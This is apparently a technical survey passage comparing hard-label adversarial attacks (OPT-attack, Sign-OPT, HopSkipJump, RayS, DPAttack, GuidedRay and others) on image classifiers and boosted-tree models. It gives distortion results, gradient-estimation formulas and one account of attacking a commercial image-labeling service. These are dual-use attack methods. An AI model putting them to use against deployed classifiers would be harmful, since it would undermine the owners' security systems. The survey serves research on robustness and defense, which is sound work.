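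Chen and colleagues describe the distortions from the two attacks as comparable, but on the ordinary 2-versus-6 model OPT-attack's distortion was 0.168 and the exact minimum was 0.064. This gap also skewed their measurement of the defense. Robust training raised OPT-attack's figure to 0.406, 2.4 times its earlier value, and the exact minimum to 0.315, 4.9 times its earlier value. OPT-attack made the defense look about half as effective as it was, because it was much further from the minimum on the ordinary model than on the robust one.

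The gap was wider on larger models. Later in 2019, Chen, Zhang, Si and colleagues published *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, which compares OPT-attack's distortion with the exact L∞ minimum on nine boosted-tree models. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used the same nine models to test several attacks, including Sign-OPT, the successor to OPT-attack. The table shows the ratio of each attack's average distortion to the minimum on the ordinary models.

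| Dataset | Input features | OPT-attack / exact minimum | OPT-attack ratio | Sign-OPT ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 10 | 0.221 / 0.210 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.064 / 0.049 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 0.047 / 0.030 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Covtype | 54 | 0.058 / 0.028 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 784 | 0.152 / 0.057 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.048 / 0.014 | 3.4 | 11.9 |
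| HIGGS | 28 | 0.015 / 0.0028 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.070 / 0.011 | 6.4 | 13.9 |
| Webspam | 254 | 0.027 / 0.00076 | 36 | 16 |

Some of these ratios are rough. The solver was so slow on Covtype, Fashion-MNIST, HIGGS and full MNIST that both groups averaged the exact minimum over only 50 examples, compared with 500 for the attacks. The webspam figures do not have this problem, and they are the worst for OPT-attack.

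The last two columns also don't show which attack is better. The two groups tested different examples, and the exact minimum for MNIST is 0.011 in one paper and 0.014 in the other. Zhang and colleagues started Sign-OPT from a single adversarial example per input, while OPT-attack by default picks the best of 100 directions. Both papers report running time rather than queries. Sign-OPT took 3.7 seconds per MNIST image and OPT-attack took 11.1, so OPT-attack may have had more chances to improve its result. It is safer to conclude that both attacks can stop very far from the minimum on large tree models.

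### Why jagged boundaries trap the search

Local minima are the likeliest cause, since a better point on a tree ensemble's boundary often lies around a more distant corner.

A two-dimensional example shows how an attack that takes only small improving steps can get stuck in a direction three times worse than the best one. Suppose the original input is at the origin, and a tree gives the wrong label everywhere that x₁ ≥ 3, and also in a narrow strip where x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5. A ray pointing right meets the first region at a distance of 3, while a ray pointing straight up meets the strip at a distance of 1. As the ray turns upward from the right, its distance to the boundary grows to 6.7 at an angle of about 63 degrees, where the ray meets the corner of the strip and the distance drops to 1.1. An attack that starts with the ray pointing right never reaches the strip, because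 every small turn from that direction increases the distance.

Large ensembles can contain many such strips, and in 784 dimensions a random starting direction is unlikely to point at a good one. A tree also tests one feature at a time, so a tiny change to a few well-chosen pixels can change the label, but a random Gaussian direction changes every pixel. Zhang and colleagues' results on MNIST fit this explanation. Sign-OPT's distortion was 14 times the minimum in the L∞ norm, 28 times in the L2 norm (1.20 against 0.043) and 110 times in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The ratio should grow in this order if the attack spreads its changes over many pixels that don't matter.

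That L2 minimum also suggests that the 0.551 Cheng's group reported for their own MNIST trees was probably much larger than the smallest change that would have worked. Dividing one number by the other wouldn't show how much larger, because Cheng's group used a different library and fewer trees.

Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these traps by abandoning continuous movement. Their leaf-tuple attack describes an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one for each tree. All inputs with the same list fill a box and get the same label. The attack checks the boxes that differ from the current one in a single leaf, finds the point in each that is closest to the original input, and moves to the closest of these points that is still misclassified. In the example above, one such move can go straight from the first region into the strip. On the MNIST model, the attack came within 2.1 times the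 minimum in 0.24 seconds, while the solver took more than six minutes. It requires access to the trees, so it does not replace OPT-attack for someone who has only labels, but it is the better tool for developers testing their own models.

### Tree models in recent security work

The idea that trees resist attack because they lack gradients is still in use. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for detecting network intrusions, adds two kinds of boosted trees to its classifiers partly because gradient-based attack directions are "largely uninformative" on them. That is true, and the lack of useful gradients may stop an attacker who depends on them. But OPT-attack showed in 2018 that it offers no protection against an attacker who measures distances to the decision boundary.

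*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows how the choice of attack can mislead a defender. It tests random forests and boosted trees on security data with three black-box attacks: ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores; Square Attack; and HopSkipJump, which needs only labels. One of the tree models had a robustness score of 0.977 against ZOO, which looks almost perfect. Retraining on extra examples made with Square Attack was meant to make the model harder to fool, but its score against ZOO fell to 0.928. The paper attributes the drop to a smoother surface that gave ZOO gradients it could estimate, so the high first score came largely from ZOO's failure on flat step functions.

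The same retraining gave a more believable result for boosted trees on UNSW-NB15, a dataset of network traffic. Robustness rose by 0.075 against Square Attack and by 0.081 against HopSkipJump, even though the added training examples all came from Square Attack. The gain against HopSkipJump suggests that the retraining moved the boundary farther from the data.

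## Retests and successor attacks, 2019 to 2026

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced another hard-label attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* and compared it with Boundary Attack and OPT-attack. Their test is a useful check on the claims of Cheng's group because, although they had an interest in their own method winning, they had none in which of the two older attacks did better.

They used 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 100 from ImageNet, and allowed at most 25,000 queries per image. For untargeted attacks, every method started from the original image blended with just enough random noise to change the label. For targeted attacks, every method started from the same image of the target class. These are some of the median L2 distortions for untargeted attacks:

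| Dataset and network | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT-attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 5,000 | 5.45 | 3.76 | 1.67 |
| MNIST, small network | 20,000 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

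OPT-attack produced smaller distortions than Boundary Attack in ten of the twelve L2 settings at 5,000 queries, but larger ones in all twelve at 20,000. At 20,000 queries, the difference was tiny on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet OPT-attack's distortion was nearly twice Boundary Attack's. HopSkipJump beat both by a wide margin in almost every setting. On ImageNet it reached a distortion of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, which neither older attack had matched after 5,000.

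The original experiments could not have shown this, because the shortest OPT-attack runs in the untargeted comparison used about 23,000 queries on MNIST and 71,000 on ImageNet. The common starting point may also have hurt OPT-attack, which normally picks the best of 100 random directions. But testing those directions also takes queries, so it's hard to say how much the common starting point mattered.

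Boundary Attack also beat OPT-attack in eleven of the twelve L∞ settings at 20,000 queries. That result is less informative because the test compared the smallest distances reached, while OPT-attack's own L∞ version looks for any adversarial example within a preset limit.

HopSkipJump works from a misclassified point x close to the boundary and estimates which way the boundary faces there. It draws B random unit vectors u, adds a small multiple δ of each to x, and submits the results. Let φ be +1 for a probe that the classifier mislabels and −1 for one that it labels correctly, and let φ̄ be the average over all the probes. The estimate is

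1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ − φ̄) u

The point is never exactly on the boundary, so one label usually comes up more often than the other, and subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise this causes. The attack steps along the estimated direction, halving the step until the new point is misclassified, then returns to the boundary by binary search along the line toward the original image. It uses 100 probes in the first round and more in later rounds.

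HopSkipJump uses every probe in its estimate, including those that land on the correctly labeled side, which Boundary Attack would mostly waste. It also avoids the query-heavy binary searches that OPT-attack runs inside its estimate.

### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

Sign-OPT, which Cheng and colleagues published at ICLR in 2020, removes the same expense while still minimizing g(θ). OPT-attack measures how much the distance changes when the ray turns slightly. Sign-OPT asks only whether the distance grows or shrinks, and a single query at the current distance answers that:

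sign( g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ) = +1 if f( x₀ + g(θ) · (θ + βu)/‖θ + βu‖ ) = y₀, and −1 otherwise

If the label at that point is still correct, the boundary is farther away in the new direction. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer. (The first of these inferences can fail when the new ray crosses a thin misclassified region before reaching the test point.) The attack multiplies each random direction by its sign, averages the results and moves θ the opposite way:

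ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sign( g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ) · u,  θ ← θ − ηĝ

Cheng's group set Q, the number of directions, to 200. They kept the line search for the step size η and measured g precisely only after the direction had moved.

Ma and colleagues later calculated how much accuracy the signs lose. For q random directions at right angles to one another, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient has an expected value of

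(1/d) · ( 2(q − 1)/π + 1 )

If the attacker measured exact slopes along q random directions in d dimensions, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be about q/d, because q such directions capture that share of a vector's squared length on average. Using only the signs of the slopes keeps about 2/π of that, or 64%. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, 200 sign queries give a typical cosine of about 0.20, while OPT-attack's 20 exact slopes take about 240 queries and give about 0.08. Signs give the better estimate because the attacker can test many more directions with a similar number of queries.

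Cheng's group tested the attack on 100 images per dataset. The percentages below are the share of ImageNet images for which each attack found a distortion below 3.0.

| Attack | MNIST, 14,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 | ImageNet, 30,000 | ImageNet, 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.13 | 0.78 | 17.40 (16.6%) | 4.62 (41.6%) |
| OPT-attack | 1.76 | 0.33 | 16.77 (14.0%) | 4.27 (34.0%) |
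| Sign-OPT | 1.09 | 0.13 | 2.99 (50.0%) | 1.21 (90.0%) |

Cheng and colleagues say Sign-OPT needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. The ImageNet results support at least the lower figure, since Sign-OPT did better with 30,000 queries than OPT-attack did with 160,000. On MNIST, Sign-OPT's distortion was 1.54 after 4,000 queries, lower than OPT-attack's after 14,000.

Sign-OPT's convergence theorem is weaker than OPT-attack's. It bounds the expected gradient norm by a constant times √d/√T + d/√Q, where d is the number of input dimensions, T the number of iterations and Q the number of directions sampled per step. The second term doesn't shrink as T grows. For an MNIST image and 200 directions it is about 55, and reducing it to 1 would take more than 600,000 directions per step. The theorem therefore doesn't explain Sign-OPT's good results.

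Cheng's group compared Sign-OPT with HopSkipJump on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that they needed similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, while Sign-OPT sometimes reached a lower distortion by the end. Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern on 1,000 ImageNet images with a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image classifier. HopSkipJump's average distortion was lower after 2,000 queries (19.4 against 25.3), but Sign-OPT's was lower after 10,000 (4.6 against 5.6).

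### Why the tests disagree about Boundary Attack

In the Sign-OPT tests, OPT-attack has lower distortion than Boundary Attack in every column, but in the HopSkipJump tests, Boundary Attack does better than OPT-attack in every L2 setting at 20,000 queries.

On small images, the different query budgets are enough to explain the disagreement between the two papers. The Sign-OPT table stops at 14,000 queries for MNIST and 12,000 for CIFAR-10. Boundary Attack improves very slowly at first and then quickly, and it probably overtakes OPT-attack between those points and 20,000 queries. Where the budgets are close, the papers mostly agree. OPT-attack's distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.77 in both, after 4,000 queries in one and 5,000 in the other, although the networks were different.

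The caption of the Sign-OPT table calls its figures averages, but they are probably medians. The text describes the ImageNet result of 2.99 as a median, and throughout the table the reported distortion is below the success threshold exactly when at least half of the images have distortions below it. The difference matters when comparing these figures with the original OPT-attack experiments, which mainly reported averages.

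On ImageNet the two sets of results conflict, because Boundary Attack did much worse in the Sign-OPT test than in Chen and colleagues' test. Chen and colleagues report a median of 2.71 at 20,000 queries, so at least half of their images were below 3.0 by then. In the Sign-OPT test, only 41.6% were below 3.0 after 160,000 queries. Both groups attacked a ResNet-50, and the choice between averages and medians can't explain the gap, since it doesn't affect the share of images below a threshold.

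Different starting points may explain why Boundary Attack did worse in the Sign-OPT test than in the HopSkipJump test. Its distortion was still 209.63 after 4,000 queries in the Sign-OPT test, compared with 36.86 after 1,000 in the HopSkipJump test, so it seems to have begun much farther from the original image. That is odd, because both groups used Foolbox, and Chen's group describe their blended start as Foolbox's default for Boundary Attack. A different software version or different settings could also be the cause. OPT-attack did worse in the Sign-OPT test too, with a distortion of 16.77 after 30,000 queries, compared with 5.26 after 20,000 in the HopSkipJump test.

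For an attacker with about 20,000 queries, the HopSkipJump test is a better comparison of OPT-attack and Boundary Attack than the Sign-OPT test, because it used the same starting points for both and, on the small datasets, ten times as many images. With more than 100,000 queries, the two attacks perform similarly, and their ranking can depend on the measure. At 160,000 queries in the Sign-OPT test, OPT-attack had slightly lower distortion, but Boundary Attack had brought more images below a distortion of 3.0.

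### Ray search with discrete directions

OPT-attack fits the definition of a decision-based query attack in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks by Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), as do Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Ma and colleagues divide this group into boundary-search attacks, which move a misclassified point along the decision boundary, and ray-search attacks, which look for the best direction from the original image. They name OPT-attack, Sign-OPT and RayS as typical ray-search attacks.

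Chen and Gu's RayS (2020) drops gradient estimation. It considers only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, so adding r times such a direction to the image changes every pixel value by r, and r is the L∞ distortion. The search starts with all entries at +1. It flips the signs in one half of the image, then in the other, and keeps a flip if the boundary is nearer in the new direction. It then does the same with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

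Flipping half the entries turns the ray by 90 degrees, so RayS can jump past a ridge that would stop OPT-attack's small turns. However, RayS was designed only for untargeted L∞ attacks.

### Adding substitute models and momentum

Prior-OPT, which Ma and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, keeps the objective g(θ) and adds information from substitute models. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, 200 random sign queries typically give a gradient estimate with a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 to the true gradient, so even a rough approximation from a substitute model can help. The attacker finds where the current ray crosses the substitute model's boundary and computes the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss at that point. This gradient points along the gradient of the substitute model's own g.

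The attack then measures the real slope along this suggested direction, using binary searches on the target model. It also combines the random directions into one by the sign method and measures the slope along that. It weights each direction by its measured slope, so a misleading substitute has little influence. According to their analysis, one substitute improves the estimate if the cosine between its gradient and the true gradient exceeds roughly √(2/(πd)), which is about 0.002 for such a photograph.

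A better estimate at each step doesn't always lead to a better final result. Against the Vision Transformer, Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 as its only substitute had an average distortion of 5.20 after 10,000 queries, worse than Sign-OPT's 4.57. Adding a second substitute that was partly a transformer reduced the distortion to 3.61.

ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, adds momentum, a standard way of speeding up gradient descent. They still state the problem as minimizing g(θ), citing Cheng's group. Their attack keeps a second vector that accumulates past updates. At each step it mixes this vector with the current direction, estimates the gradient at the resulting "lookahead" direction, and uses that estimate to update both. A variant called PARS-OPT also uses substitute models.

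These are average L2 distortions from their untargeted tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, after 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Substitute models | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 11.65 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 8.79 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 9.30 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT, reduced space | none | 3.92 | 3.99 |
| QEBA, reduced space | none | 3.66 | 7.02 |
| Prior-OPT | one | 4.03 | 9.62 |
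| Prior-OPT | two | 3.12 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | two | 3.05 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone reduced distortion by 27% on the Swin Transformer but increased it by 6% on Inception-v4. It helped more in targeted attacks, where ARS-OPT reached a distortion of 12.69 on Inception-v4 after 20,000 queries, compared with 16.28 for Sign-OPT.

Searching a smaller space made a much bigger difference. The reduced version of ARS-OPT draws random directions from a 56 × 56 × 3 space, about 28 times smaller than the full Inception-v4 input. Its distortion was 58% lower than the full version's on Inception-v4 and 45% lower on the Swin Transformer. QEBA, which applies the same idea to HopSkipJump, did even better on Inception-v4. Much of the recent progress therefore comes from choosing better directions to test, in boundary search as well as ray search.

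Xu and colleagues also prove a faster convergence rate, on the order of 1/T² after T iterations, for an idealized version of their attack. The proof assumes that g is convex, but a continuous, finite g can be convex only if it is the same in every direction, in which case no direction is better than another. This is because g doesn't depend on the length of θ, so it levels off at both ends of any straight line that misses the origin, and a convex function that stays bounded along an infinite line must be constant on that line. The theorem may help explain why momentum is worth trying, but the evidence that it works is experimental.

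### The ray-search attacks of 2026

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say OPT-attack "pioneered" the optimization approach, but their DPAttack follows RayS. DPAttack chooses a better starting direction without any queries. It adds noise to the image's frequency components, with more noise in the components that vary most across the image, and keeps only the signs of the resulting pixel changes. It then refines the direction by flipping whole runs of pixels that share a sign, whereas RayS's fixed blocks would split those runs.

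In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, with 200 ImageNet images and an L∞ limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries. ADBA, an earlier improvement on RayS, succeeded on 22.5%, and RayS itself on 16.5%. Fifty queries are too few for OPT-attack to finish comparing its 100 starting directions. DPAttack's advantage shrank as the query budget grew. At 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of images, ADBA on 93.5% and RayS on 89.5%.

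The same group used DPAttack against Google's commercial image-labeling service under the same limit, and it succeeded on every test image with an average of 19 queries. That would cost about five cents per image at the price Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2018 for another service.

Targeted attacks remain harder, partly because most rays never reach the chosen class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured this for directions made only of +1s and −1s. They took the signs of the difference between an ImageNet photograph and another image, then checked whether the resulting ray ever reached the target class. It did in 0.5% of cases when the other image came from a different class, and in 10.1% when it came from the target class. OPT-attack avoids this by aiming straight at an image of the target class, which its ray is certain to reach. Keeping only the signs changes the direction,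 so the ray may never reach that class.

GuidedRay makes many variants of a target-class image by rotating, cropping or recoloring it or adding noise. It converts each variant into a direction whose entries are all +1 or −1 and tests that direction with one query. Once a test point gets the target label, the attack refines that direction with the RayS search. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with an L∞ limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 81.0% of 1,000 images. Bounce, the strongest of the five rival attacks, succeeded on 69.5%, HopSkipJump on 51.8%, RayS on 38.9% and Sign-OPT on 8.0%.

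All four of these papers from 2025 and 2026 cite OPT-attack, but none includes it in its main comparisons. Three run Sign-OPT instead, and Liu and colleagues run neither. Ma and colleagues write that ray search attracted less research than boundary search because it had not proved more query-efficient. In their own untargeted L2 tests, however, the ray-search attack Sign-OPT beat the boundary-search attack HopSkipJump after 10,000 queries on both Inception-v4 and the Vision Transformer. Little of that advantage carried over to targeted attacks under a tight L∞ limit, where Sign-OPT reached 8.0% in the GuidedRay test.
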